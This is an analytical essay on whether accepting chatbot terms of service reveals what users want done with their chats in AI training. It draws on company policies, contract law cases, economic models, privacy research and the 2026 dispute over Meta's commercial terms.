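# Does Agreeing to Terms of Service Show What People Want Done With Their Data in AI Training?

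## What users agree to, and what the agreement is said to show

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text to predict what comes next. Some of that text comes from people's use of the chatbots, including the questions they type, the answers they get, the files they upload and the ratings they leave. In the United States, chatbot companies cite their terms of service as permission to train on this material. Users accept those terms by pressing a button or by continuing to use the product. Lawyers, economists and philosophers disagree about whether that acceptance is also evidence of what users want.

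Take an adult in the United States who opens a free ChatGPT account. She enters an email address, presses the button that creates the account and starts typing. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026, she has now agreed to the following, among other things:

- OpenAI may use what she types and what she gets back to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services. She can opt out of training by following instructions on another page.
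- OpenAI may use any feedback she gives, without restriction and without paying her.
- She answers for whatever she enters and promises that she has the rights to it.
- She takes most disputes to private arbitration instead of a court, unless she fills in a form within 30 days, and she waives jury trials and class actions.
- The most OpenAI can owe her, as far as the law allows such a limit, is $100 or what she paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is more.
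- OpenAI may change the terms. It gives 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm her; other changes apply as soon as it posts them. If she disagrees, she must stop using the service.

In the clause that grants the permission, OpenAI mentions only improving its services. The word "train" appears in the next paragraph, which explains how to refuse. OpenAI details what it collects in a separate document, its *US privacy policy* (2026), which is not part of the contract. It collects her prompts, uploaded files, images and audio, her approximate location, and, since she is on the free plan, which ads she looks at. Training is therefore one of several things she accepted with a single press.

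Lawyers distinguish two ways of agreeing online. In click-through consent, also called clickwrap, people agree to terms by pressing a button or ticking a box, usually without opening the terms. Browsewrap terms are said to bind visitors because they use the site. Chatbot companies combine the two. OpenAI's terms use browsewrap language, "By using our Services, you agree to these Terms", although most account holders will also have pressed something. The difference is clearest for people who use ChatGPT without an account, who have accepted nothing at sign-up. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a training switch for them too, which they must find and turn off in each browser. Nguyen (2024), who had designed thousands of interface elements, described the standard consent design in remarks for the US Federal Trade Commission as a small, fleeting pop-up with a checkbox or an "I agree"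 button.

A third way users agree to terms is by continuing to use a service after the terms change. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), anyone who keeps using Claude after Anthropic posts new terms or gives notice of them has agreed to them. A person who accepted a contract that did not allow training on her chats may later become party to one that does, simply by continuing to use Claude.

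### Training on chats in the companies' current terms

The broadest comparison comes from King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. They collected 28 documents from six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), mostly as they stood in May 2025, and coded them by hand using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. They concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default, without users having to do anything.

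The evidence for this conclusion is thin for Amazon. Its written policies did not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice inside the chatbot, which mentions keeping interactions to improve "AI models"; the entry for Amazon in their summary table is "Not Specified". The other companies mostly write that they "may" train on chats, and the researchers take this to mean that they do, unless they disclaim it. That reading seems sensible, but a privacy policy sets out what a company allows itself to do, and outsiders cannot tell from it how many chats are used in training.

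The same researchers had trouble finding the rules. For OpenAI alone they had to read six documents, four of them FAQ pages. At nearly every company, they found practices in secondary documents that the main privacy policy left out. Most of the companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary documents. Few users read even the main policy, and one who read it carefully could still have missed the terms on training.

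OpenAI's pages, as of November 2026, confirm the pattern for ChatGPT. On Free, Plus and Pro accounts, the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on until the user turns it off. For Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, and for developers using OpenAI's programming interface, OpenAI does not train on content by default. The default therefore differs between individuals and organisations. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system and describe the protected tier as paying customers, but Plus and Pro subscribers also pay. The customers most likely to have a lawyer read the contract are the ones whose content is excluded by default, which is suggestive. But businesses also have trade secrets and duties of confidentiality that most individuals lack, so the contrast does not show what individuals would choose.

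Turning the switch off does not stop all training on a user's content. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a separate setting for the wider working environment. In special-access sessions for sensitive security work, OpenAI may train on content whether the switch is on or off. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

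Google has a similar arrangement for its Gemini chatbot, though the evidence on the default is older. In March 2025, Google (2025) wrote that the activity setting was on by default for adults and that users under 18 could choose to turn it on. In May 2026, Google (2026) still offered a setting that controls whether users' data improves its AI. It added that when activity-keeping is off, it still uses chats to respond and to protect its users and itself, including with human reviewers. For Microsoft and Meta, the best comparison is still from May 2025, when King and colleagues found a way to opt out at Microsoft but no clear one at Meta.

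### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to be the exception. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2024), it did not train on users' chats unless its systems had flagged them for safety review, the user had reported them (for example through a rating), or the user had "explicitly opted in". At the end of August 2025, it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the change as giving users "the choice to allow their data to be used" to improve Claude. The permission covers new chats and old ones that the user resumes. If users grant it, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic extended the deadline for existing users to decide from September 28 to October 8, after which they had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

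Two press accounts agree on the main features of the screen that existing users saw. Field's report for The Verge, *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025), describes a pop-up headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies" in large letters, with a big black "Accept" button at the bottom. In smaller print, Anthropic asked users to allow training on their chats and coding sessions, beside a switch it had already set to "On". The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025) adds that the "Not now" button, which put off the decision, was faint. A dark pattern is an interface that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.

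Sources differ on whether this change made training opt-in or opt-out. Anthropic's announcement does not use the words "opt in", but the consumer version of its *Is my data used for model training?* lists users who choose to allow training and then users who join by "otherwise explicitly opting in", which implies that the first group opted in too. King and colleagues describe the change as a switch to "opt-out by default", though one of their footnotes gets this backwards. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, also describes a move from opt-in to opt-out. In the contract itself, Anthropic reserves the right to train on chats "unless you opt out of training through your account settings".

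Opt-in means a company uses a person's data only if they act to allow it, while opt-out means it uses the data unless they act to refuse. The training choice was opt-out, because a user who pressed "Accept" and left the switch alone had given permission, and refusing took an extra step. Anthropic's description still has some merit. Users could refuse with one tap on the same screen, and existing users had to answer that screen before they could continue past the deadline, so anyone who never did lost access and was not silently enrolled. The Decoder's summary, that anyone who had not opted out by the deadline would be allowing training, leaves this out.

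The screen produced the same record for someone who read the small print and was glad to help as for someone who pressed the black button to get back to work. Changing one's mind later has a limited effect. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user who turns the setting off keeps her chats out of future training runs, but they stay in runs that have begun and in models already trained. Anthropic has kept the setting through later revisions, and in July 2026 it repeated in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that users can control whether it trains on their conversations.

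### Consent, preference and preference data

Consent here means authorising an act that would otherwise wrong the person who consents, as when a homeowner tells a neighbour to come in. A preference, by contrast, is a person's ranking of one option above another, given what they understand the options to be. Economists can't observe this ranking directly, so they often infer it from what the person chose when other options were open. A preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference. Preference data are records of choices or ratings from which a model or an analyst infers what people want.

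AI developers make heavy use of such records. In a common method, training from human feedback, people see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer then needs a way to turn many such choices into scores, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each option a number u for how much it is worth to the chooser, and it sets the probability of a choice at

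P(A chosen over B) = exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B))

If the two answers have the same score, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If A scores one unit higher, people choose it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores two units higher, about 88 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these percentages. The developer uses the formula in reverse to find the scores that would have made people's actual choices most likely, then trains the chatbot to give answers that would score well.

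Using the formula this way assumes that the chooser knows what the two options are, and that only the options' values and random mistakes affect the choice. It also assumes that mistakes become rarer as the gap between those values widens. This is a rough but usable description of a paid rater who has just read two answers side by side.

The same formula can be applied to the Anthropic screen, with A for "train on my chats" and B for "do not". If 90 per cent of users left the switch on, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the formula would give A a lead of about 2.2 units, which looks like a strong preference for training. The lead would be the same if most of those users had never noticed the switch, because the formula has no term for the switch's default setting or for whether anyone saw it. Adding such terms would require evidence about noticing and defaults that the clicks do not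 contain.

The companies' own language makes the confusion easy. Anthropic tells new users that they can "select your preference" at sign-up, where "preference" means the position of a switch. OpenAI writes that training data help it understand "user needs and preferences", meaning what people want from a chatbot. Behind the one word there are at least three separate things:

1. Wanting the company to use one's data. This is an attitude, and a person can have it or lack it whatever the switch says.
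2. The ratings and chats that the company collects under the terms. These are preference data, and they are mostly about answers, recipes, code and so on. They are rarely about data use.
3. What a company, an analyst or an automated system infers about a person from the fact that they accepted.

A user who has turned training off might press thumbs down because Claude got a date wrong. This records a preference about an answer and, under the terms, also permits Anthropic to train on that conversation despite her setting. It doesn't establish that she wants the training, and if the setting is the only evidence, she probably doesn't. An analyst who took her thumbs down as a sign that she was happy to contribute would be confusing her preference about the answer, and the permission attached to it, with what she wants done with her data.

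People who defend or attack click-through consent are arguing over one or more of three claims. The first is that the click authorises the use, so the company does not wrong the user by training on her chats. The second is that the click shows she wants the training, or at least prefers the service with training to going without. The third is that the click makes the practice legitimate, meaning that the company has the moral standing to impose it on people, which is different from the practice being lawful or popular.

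Authorising AI training on one's data is different from wanting it. A user may dislike the training but understand the terms and accept them because she needs the chatbot for work. If her consent is valid, she has authorised something she does not want. Another user may be happy for a company to learn from his chats but has authorised nothing because no company has ever asked him. It is even harder to show from users' acceptance that the training is legitimate, because chats often include other people's information, such as a sister's illness or a colleague's email, and those people did not accept the terms.

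Most of the disagreement is over the second claim, that clicks show what users want, and how far it supports the third, about legitimacy. If the second claim is true, a company can say that it trains on users' data with their support, which gives it some answer to people who question its standing to do so. Otherwise, the company may still have permission, but it needs another argument for its legitimacy.

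## The case that clicking "I agree" reveals a preference

Most people who defend this view accept that users don't read the terms. They still think that choosing to use a service is good evidence of what users want, because people seldom start using something they expect to leave them worse off.

### Taking the service with its terms

An argument from revealed preference starts with the options a person had. The woman who opened a free ChatGPT account could either accept OpenAI's terms or go without ChatGPT. Suppose the service is worth v to her and she expects the terms to make her worse off by c, counting lost privacy, weaker legal rights and anything else she minds. She signs up if v is greater than c, so her signing up is evidence that it is. She can dislike the terms and still prefer having the account, just as a tenant can resent paying rent and still want the flat.

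A defender can add that people can object in a survey without giving anything up, whereas acting on the objection means giving up a useful chatbot. On this view, a user who says she hates AI training but keeps chatting dislikes the training less than she values the chatbot.

Frank Easterbrook, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, gave the best-known legal version of this reasoning in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which it sold on discs. It charged the public about $150 and businesses more. To stop businesses from using the cheaper version, it included a licence in the consumer box that forbade commercial use. Lawyers call such terms shrinkwrap, after the plastic around the box. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and sold access to the listings online for less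 than ProCD charged. The trial court held that the licence didn't bind him, because he couldn't have read it before he paid.

Easterbrook reversed that decision. He reasoned that a seller may propose a contract that the buyer accepts by using the product, and that Zeidenberg had used it after the licence appeared on his screen, when he could have returned the discs. People often pay before they see the terms, as they do with insurance policies, airline tickets and the warranty inside a radio's box.

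He also made an economic argument, which matters more for the question of preference. Terms of use, he wrote, are as much a part of the product as the size of the database, and "[c]ompetition among vendors, not judicial revision of a package's contents" protects consumers. The licence helped even buyers who never read it, because without it ProCD could not have charged households less than businesses, and the household price would probably have gone up.

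A year later, in *Hill v. Gateway 2000* (1997), Easterbrook applied the same reasoning to a couple who had ordered a computer by telephone. The box contained terms, including an arbitration clause, that would apply unless they returned the computer within 30 days. The Hills kept it longer than that and then sued over its quality. They admitted noticing the terms but said they had not read closely enough to find the arbitration clause. Easterbrook enforced it. He argued that if clerks had to read the whole contract aloud on the telephone, most callers would not listen and all of them would end up paying for the clerks' time, so letting buyers approve the terms or return the product was cheaper for everyone. A chatbot user is in a better position than the Hills, since she can read the terms before she starts and has no product to return.

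Both rulings are about whether a contract existed, which has more to do with authorisation than with preference. Zeidenberg plainly did not want a ban on commercial use. The argument about competition is needed to show that the terms suit a user as well as bind her.

To illustrate that argument with invented numbers, suppose training on a user's chats is worth $3 a month to a chatbot company but bothers her as much as losing $8 a month. A rival could drop the training term and charge her $5 more. She would be $3 better off and the rival would make $2 more than it gave up, so the term should disappear. If the training bothered her only as much as losing $1 a month, a rival that dropped the term would have to charge $3 more to break even. She wouldn't pay that, so the term should survive. If competition works like this, the terms that last are those most buyers would rather accept than pay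 to remove, and a user who clicks without reading gets roughly the contract she would have chosen.

This is the best argument for the view, but it depends on buyers noticing when a rival offers better terms. The six developers that King and colleagues compared all seem to train on chats by default. That could be because users don't mind enough to pay for anything else, or because so few notice that no company would win customers by competing on the point.

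### Why not reading can be rational

Reading a contract is worthwhile only if the chance that it changes the reader's decision, multiplied by what the change would save her, is greater than the cost of her time. Suppose the terms take half an hour to read and she values her time at $20 an hour, so reading costs $10. If she has a one in a hundred chance of finding something bad enough to send her elsewhere, and going elsewhere would save her $200, reading is worth only $2 to her, so she should click without reading. Economists call this rational ignorance. Anthony Downs made the idea famous in 1957 when he explained that voters don't study politics because a single vote hardly ever decides anything, so studying is rarely worth the time.

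A user who stays rationally ignorant by not reading a contract still makes a choice when agreeing to it. It is a choice under uncertainty, like buying a used car without taking the engine apart. Easterbrook made the same point in *Hill*, writing that people who accept "take the risk that the unread terms may in retrospect prove unwelcome".

But it also changes what the click is evidence of. If she is gambling on unread terms, her click shows that the gamble looked worth taking given her guess about the terms, not that she likes the terms she got. She usually bases that guess on the company's reputation, other contracts she has lived with, or not having heard of any trouble. A user who guessed that OpenAI's terms were about payment and abuse, and gave no thought to training, has made a sensible decision about her time but hasn't ranked training against any alternative.

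Karl Llewellyn, the law professor who led the drafting of the US Uniform Commercial Code, had described such a buyer's position in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He separated the few terms that the parties actually bargain over, which he called the dickered terms, from the boilerplate on the seller's form. He thought the buyer gives "a blanket assent (not a specific assent)" to whatever boilerplate is on the form, so long as it is not unreasonable or indecent and does not undercut the dickered terms.

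A person who opens a free ChatGPT account bargains for little more than a chatbot at no charge. Whether her blanket assent to the other terms covers training depends on whether training is a reasonable thing to find on the form. There is a decent case that it is, since the practice is common and she can switch it off. But a person who types in her sister's symptoms may reasonably think she is using a tool in private, and a term that lets her questions be used to build other products might change the bargain as she understood it.

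People often cite Llewellyn in support of enforcing unread terms, and he does support it within those limits. But his argument gives little support to the claim that agreeing reveals a preference. Under his test, terms bind the buyer if they are reasonable, and a court could decide that without knowing what this buyer wants. He also denied outright that the buyer had agreed to the particular clause, and a company would need to show that agreement before it could say that its users want their chats used for training.

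### How a few readers might protect everyone else

Defenders of the view argue that even if it is rational for each user to skip the terms, an informed minority of buyers keeps them tolerable by reading them and going elsewhere when they dislike what they find. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde developed this argument in a 1979 article on when courts should intervene in markets where buyers know little. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, call it a cornerstone of the law-and-economics approach to standard contracts.

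The arithmetic is simple. Let a seller make a profit of m on each buyer, and let a harsh new term add g to that. If a share f of buyers read the term and leave because of it, the seller's profit per original buyer goes from m to

(1 − f)(m + g)

which is more than m only if f is less than g/(m + g). With a profit of $10 per buyer and a term that adds $1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If one buyer in ten would leave, the seller does better without the term, and the other nine get the benefit of a clause they never saw.

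This works only if the seller gives everyone the same terms and the people who read them object to the same things that people who don't read them would. The readers also need another seller with better terms. There must be enough readers too, which is doubtful because Bakos and colleagues found that only one or two in every 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence.

Free chatbots fit the model badly in two further ways. First, a software shop that loses a customer loses the sale price, whereas a company that loses a free user may lose little apart from her data. If a free account brings in $1 from other sources and training adds another $1, the formula gives a threshold of one half, meaning that half the users would have to leave before the term stopped being profitable. Second, the opt-out switch lets attentive users refuse training and stay. This is good for them, but it removes their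 reason to leave, so their attention does nothing for the users who never noticed the term. The exemption for business accounts has a similar effect, because it takes careful readers out of the pool of users who might leave.

### People who say they value privacy give data away cheaply

Defenders of the view also cite the privacy paradox, which is the finding that people say in surveys that privacy matters a great deal to them but then hand over personal data for very little in return. If actions are better evidence than words, this pattern suggests that users who would object to AI training in a survey don't mind it much, and that most of them would have allowed it if the company had asked.

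*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), by Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, reports a well-known experiment. In the autumn of 2014, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered each of the university's 4,494 undergraduates $100 in bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. The researchers surveyed them about privacy and asked for their friends' email addresses, offering a randomly chosen half of the students a free pizza to share with those friends. A small share of the students who were not offered pizza entered false addresses to protect their friends, and that share was roughly half as large among those who were. Students who had said they cared about privacy responded to the pizza much as the others did.

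The students also had to pick a digital wallet to hold the bitcoin, from four that differed in how much they exposed to the public, the wallet company and the government. The researchers varied the order in which the wallets appeared, and this affected which one students picked, often against the privacy concerns they had just expressed. Showing some students reassuring but irrelevant information about encryption made them less likely to avoid surveillance.

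The pizza result supports the view. The students were asked directly for the information, so they knew what they were giving up, and some gave it up for a slice of pizza. The information belonged to their friends, which makes it an odd measure of how much the students valued their own privacy, but a fair match for chats that mention other people. The wallet results weaken the view. If moving an option up a list changes who picks it, then the choice partly reflects the order of the list. Anyone who uses this experiment to show that behaviour reveals what people really value has to explain why the behaviour was so easy to change.

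In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove objected to the whole inference. He argued that there is no paradox to explain, because surveys measure how much people value privacy in general, while experiments record decisions about a particular risk, with particular information going to a particular recipient. A student who gives a university research project a few email addresses has decided that this disclosure looks safe enough. It doesn't follow that she would let her bank publish her statements, or that she thinks privacy laws are a waste of time. The price people put on privacy can vary even within one kind of decision. In a gift-card experiment by Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), it depended on which card people started with.

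Solove is right about the general claim, and anyone who says that users "don't really care about privacy" because they click is making the unsupported inference he describes. A careful defender can claim only that this user, in this context, preferred the chatbot with training to no chatbot. Solove's argument doesn't apply to that narrower claim. But the claim requires the user to have known what she was trading, as the MIT students did, and pressing a button to create an account is not much like answering a direct question about one's friends.

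### Meta's commercial terms of 2026

In October and November 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, provided something close to a live test of whether people who read terms of service can discipline a company. It had drafted new terms, starting on October 30, for every business that uses its products. They covered any firm that manages a Facebook Page or a WhatsApp channel, even one that never buys an advertisement, as Kubicki (2026) explained in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*.

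One new paragraph authorised Meta to send automated software to the websites "associated with your products or services", copy what it found there, and use the content to "train" and improve Meta's products. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI*, compared the draft with the March 2024 version and found no similar paragraph in the older text. Meta didn't define "associated with", so a newspaper could read the clause as covering its entire archive. A business that objected could refuse only if it stopped using Meta's business products.

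Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based publication about journalism, reported the clause on October 15 after asking three legal experts to read it. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade body for US publishers, called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal". Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the update was meant to collect accurate information about products for sale and was "not about scraping news sites". Meta also said that it was only combining language from several existing documents, and that publishers could still keep its crawlers out with robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated visitors may read.

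*Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that within a day Meta had removed the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products". Meta kept the word "develop". Lawyers told Nieman Lab that the new wording still allowed broad scraping, as quoted in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026). On October 23, Meta postponed the start date to November 20, saying it needed time to explain the changes.

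On October 28 a Norwegian court suspended Meta's new business terms at the request of 180 media companies, according to ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026). A Brazilian court also issued a preliminary injunction. On October 30 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) opened an inquiry into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position, but it has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law. Two US senators, one from each party, asked Meta to withdraw the terms. By November 5 Meta had taken down the draft and paused the changes without setting a new date. Meta has since announced a three-stage consultation and expects to show publishers and regulators a new draft early in 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026).

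Some of this supports the informed-minority argument. A handful of people read a contract, and everyone with a business account benefited, including the owner of a bakery's Facebook Page who had never heard of the clause. It also suggests that the number of customers who open the terms understates the minority's influence, because one reporter who reads them can inform everyone else.

But in the theory, readers discipline a seller by leaving, and none of the accounts describes many publishers leaving Meta. They complained, lobbied and sued. They could do this because they had trade associations, lawyers, newspapers to print their complaints in, and competition authorities willing to listen. The Norwegian association that backed the lawsuit represents newspapers with about 97 per cent of the country's circulation. Easterbrook relied on competition among vendors to protect customers, and the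 publishers' central complaint was that Meta faced too little of it for them to go elsewhere.

What the publishers want also differs somewhat from what everyone else might want. The Norwegian companies asked Meta to use journalism in AI products only under a separate, voluntary, paid agreement. If Meta agreed, the publishers, who read its terms most attentively, would have their own deal, and the bakery would be left with whatever remained in the standard form. In *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms*, Manic (2026) warns businesses not to expect the pushback to work a second time.

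The pause may also have changed less than it seems to. Meta's existing terms remain in force, and Southern (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that the current advertising terms already let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training. Those terms are narrower than the draft because they cover only businesses that buy advertisements, but they date from August 2025 and caused no comparable outcry. The UK inquiry covers the existing terms as well as the revisions, according to the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026). Meta can also already use individuals' public posts to train AI, as ABC News notes, and individuals have no trade association to object on their behalf. Anthropic went ahead with its pre-set training switch in 2025 despite critical press reports.

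The dispute also shows that a company can be on record as accepting terms it opposes. If the terms had taken effect on October 30 as planned, each of those 180 Norwegian companies would have accepted them by keeping its Facebook Page open, even while it was in court trying to stop them. Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, said that Meta was "implicitly acknowledging that permission is required" and at the same time compelling businesses to give it.

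### Preferring a bundle and preferring its parts

Those companies would have preferred Facebook without the clause, but would have chosen Facebook with it over no Facebook. Most users of most services probably feel the same way about at least one term. For example, three people might each get $20 a month of value from a chatbot. Its two contract terms allow training on their chats and require arbitration. The table gives invented figures for what each part of the bundle is worth to them per month.

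| | Chatbot | Training | Arbitration | Whole bundle | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +$20 | +$1 | −$2 | +$19 | Yes |
| Ben | +$20 | −$8 | −$2 | +$10 | Yes |
| Carla | +$20 | −$25 | −$2 | −$7 | No |

Ana likes the idea of helping to improve the model, while Ben dislikes it and would pay up to $8 a month to avoid it, but both click "I agree." An analyst who sees the two clicks can infer that each of them expected to be better off with the whole bundle than with nothing. That is informative because it rules out people like Carla, but the analyst can't tell from the clicks whether Ana or Ben wants the training.

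Ben's click does show that training costs him no more than $18 a month, because given the other figures, he would otherwise have refused. But that limit rises with the value of the service. If a better model made the chatbot worth $50 to him, he would accept even if training cost him $48. So the more useful chatbots become, the less a company can learn from people's acceptance of its terms about how much they mind training.

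To find out what Ben thinks of training, someone would have to offer him the same chatbot with and without training on his data. The European Publishers Council asked for something similar in the Meta dispute. Its director said that uses beyond the service a business had requested should need "separate, express authorisation" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints*). OpenAI and Anthropic already give individual users a version of that choice through their training switches. But Ben makes that choice through the switch, not by accepting the terms, and leaving the switch on is evidence of what he thinks of training only if he knew the switch was there.

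## The case that it is neither a preference nor consent

Many critics of click-through consent argue that if Ben never noticed the switch, he hasn't consented to the training, so the company has neither his permission nor evidence of his wishes. This view is common among American privacy scholars. Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that they are abandoning "notice and consent" "in droves". Under that approach, a company posts its practices and treats people who carry on as having agreed. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) extend the doubts to American law as a whole, which they think has come to rely more on consent even as doubts about it have grown.

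The critics disagree about whether a better consent screen would solve the problem. Some think consent works under the right conditions, while others think no wording could tell users enough. At least one would let companies keep collecting poor consent but allow them to do much less with people's data on the basis of it.

### Whether unread terms are an agreement

Margaret Jane Radin, a law professor, attacked standard terms in general in *Boilerplate* (2013). Her worst case is "sheer ignorance", in which a person loses a legal entitlement without knowing it. Her example is a hospital that used tissue removed from a patient to develop a therapy, and profited from it, without the patient's knowledge. She describes boilerplate as a "devolution or decay of the concept of voluntariness" (quoted in *Regulation Through Boilerplate*, Ben-Shahar's critical 2014 review of the book).

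The woman who asks ChatGPT about her sister's symptoms is in a similar position if she doesn't know that OpenAI may train on the conversation. Unlike the hospital, OpenAI publishes its terms and offers a way to refuse, but these don't help her if she hasn't heard of them.

Radin also objects on political grounds. Legislatures and courts give people rights, such as access to a jury or compensation for a broken contract, and firms delete those rights for millions of customers at once by putting a clause on a form. She calls the result "democratic degradation". She wants courts to refuse to enforce mass-market boilerplate and to apply the law's default rules instead. She would also let customers sue firms for intentionally depriving them of basic legal rights.

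This complaint applies better to some of the other terms the ChatGPT user accepted than to the training clause. The jury waiver, the class-action waiver and the cap on damages each take away something the law would otherwise have given her. A training clause can take away only rights that exist, and American legislatures have created few that clearly apply. About a dozen states had passed consumer privacy laws by 2023, and these mostly let people opt out of the sale of their data or its use for targeted advertising, according to *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024). Radin suggests that privacy rights might be ones nobody should be able to sign away. That is an argument for creating a right, which legislatures would have to do before a firm's terms could take it away.

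Ben-Shahar replies that ordinary deals involve just as much ignorance. Suppose Sally buys John's bicycle for $120 under a one-sentence agreement. She still knows very little about her legal position, because the law adds warranties, rules on damages and many other terms. One standard treatise has 325 pages on the warranty rules alone. If not knowing the details invalidates consent, then Sally's consent is invalid too. He also doesn't think fuller disclosure would help, since most patients don't read medical consent forms either.

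Ben-Shahar is right that consent can't require knowledge of every detail. But nobody claims that Sally agreed to the warranty rules. The law imposes them on her and John, and people with no stake in the bicycle wrote them. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its own terms and claims that the user agreed to them. Ben-Shahar answers that consumers care how the terms turn out, not who writes them, and that harsh terms lead to lower prices. He points to the queue outside an Apple shop on the day the iPhone 5 went on sale, although he counts Apple's boilerplate among the most grotesque.

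That may be a good defence of the terms, but it doesn't show that anyone agreed to them. Ben-Shahar hardly tries to show this, and he grants for the sake of argument that binding people to terms they didn't know about is offensive. On the other side, Radin argues in the language of consent, but her remedy concerns people's welfare, according to a review by Michelle Boardman summarised in Public Citizen's *Michelle Boardman Reviews Margaret Radin’s Boilerplate*. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the terms are good for people. That doesn't refute Radin's narrower claim that someone who doesn't know a clause exists hasn't agreed to that clause in particular. Llewellyn had accepted this point in 1960, though he still thought reasonable clauses should bind.

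### When a click can count as consent

In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), Richards and Hartzog argue for keeping consent and explain when to trust it. They name three defects. Consent is unwitting if people don't know what they are agreeing to, coerced if they have no acceptable way to refuse, and incapacitated if they aren't able to consent, as with a young child. Consent is most likely to be valid when companies rarely ask for it and people can easily picture the possible harm and have a reason to take the decision seriously. A decision about whether to have an operation usually meets these conditions.

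If people opening ChatGPT accounts read the terms as rarely as the software shoppers that Bakos and colleagues tracked, most of them accept the training clause without knowing it, unless they have heard about training some other way. Lack of capacity to consent is less of a concern for adults, though someone who turns to a chatbot in a mental-health crisis may be unable to weigh up data retention.

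Anthropic did somewhat better with its 2025 screen, asking existing users a specific question about training and asking it only once. But those users were also answering requests from every other site and app they used. The harm was hard to picture too, since most people can imagine a stranger reading their chats more easily than a model learning from them. And with a big "Accept" button between users and their work, their main incentive was to make the screen go away.

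In the same article, Richards and Hartzog use these defects to explain the privacy paradox. They argue that people who click away their privacy are not hypocrites revealing their "true preferences", because powerful companies can nudge and manipulate people against their own interests. This can plausibly happen, but a critic needs evidence that it happened in a given case. The MIT students' choice of wallet, which depended on the order of a list, fits the explanation better than their response to free pizza did.

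### Offers that nobody can bargain over

Ordinary users can't negotiate OpenAI's terms, such as the arbitration clause, before they sign up. People still choose whether to accept a fixed offer, as they do when they buy milk or catch a bus, although critics often treat the lack of bargaining as a kind of coercion. A fixed offer can even be fairer than bargaining, which favours customers with lawyers, such as the Norwegian publishers.

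Contract law has a strict test for coercion, or duress. According to Solove, one party must have made an improper threat that left the other no reasonable alternative. OpenAI doesn't threaten users, and it lets them turn off training on their data. Most people with a free chatbot account are therefore not "coerced" into consenting, even if their consent is "unwitting".

The charge is more convincing when a person would have to give up something she has spent years building. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) collected first-hand accounts of this for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*. They interviewed 12 people (three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers) for about an hour each, recruiting them through researchers' Slack groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums. They identified several types from the interviews, including the "reluctant data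 contributor", who would withdraw her data from AI training if she had enough information and the chance to refuse.

Sabrina (a pseudonym) is a researcher and a volunteer moderator of an online community. She knows that AI developers train language models on the community's content, and she calls herself "a reluctant participant in this". As she sees it, she can leave the community or put up with the training, and she told the interviewers that they should not take her continued work as consent.

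Other interviewees had different complaints:

- Maddie, who works for a non-profit, realised that her research blogs had probably become training data without her having any say. She also trains models on public datasets herself, and could see no way of asking everyone whose writing is in them.
- Fiona signed a contract to moderate content. Her recruiters said the job might be slightly challenging, but it consisted of gruesome videos from the war in her home country. She also hadn't realised that her work was training an AI system.
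- Katie labelled data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, until a job tagging photographs of border crossings made her wonder what the labels were for. She said most workers skip the long consent forms because "time is money".

Falen, by contrast, was glad to take part. She uses her clinical training to label therapy sessions for a mental-health AI company, and she can refuse a session that is too distressing and get another.

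Twelve interviews can't show how common reluctance is, and recruiting through advocacy lists may well have drawn more reluctant people. Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and not random. The interviews also concern public writing and data work, where people had no equivalent of ChatGPT's training switch. Still, Sabrina is a real case of someone who, like Ben, accepts a bundle while disliking the training in it.

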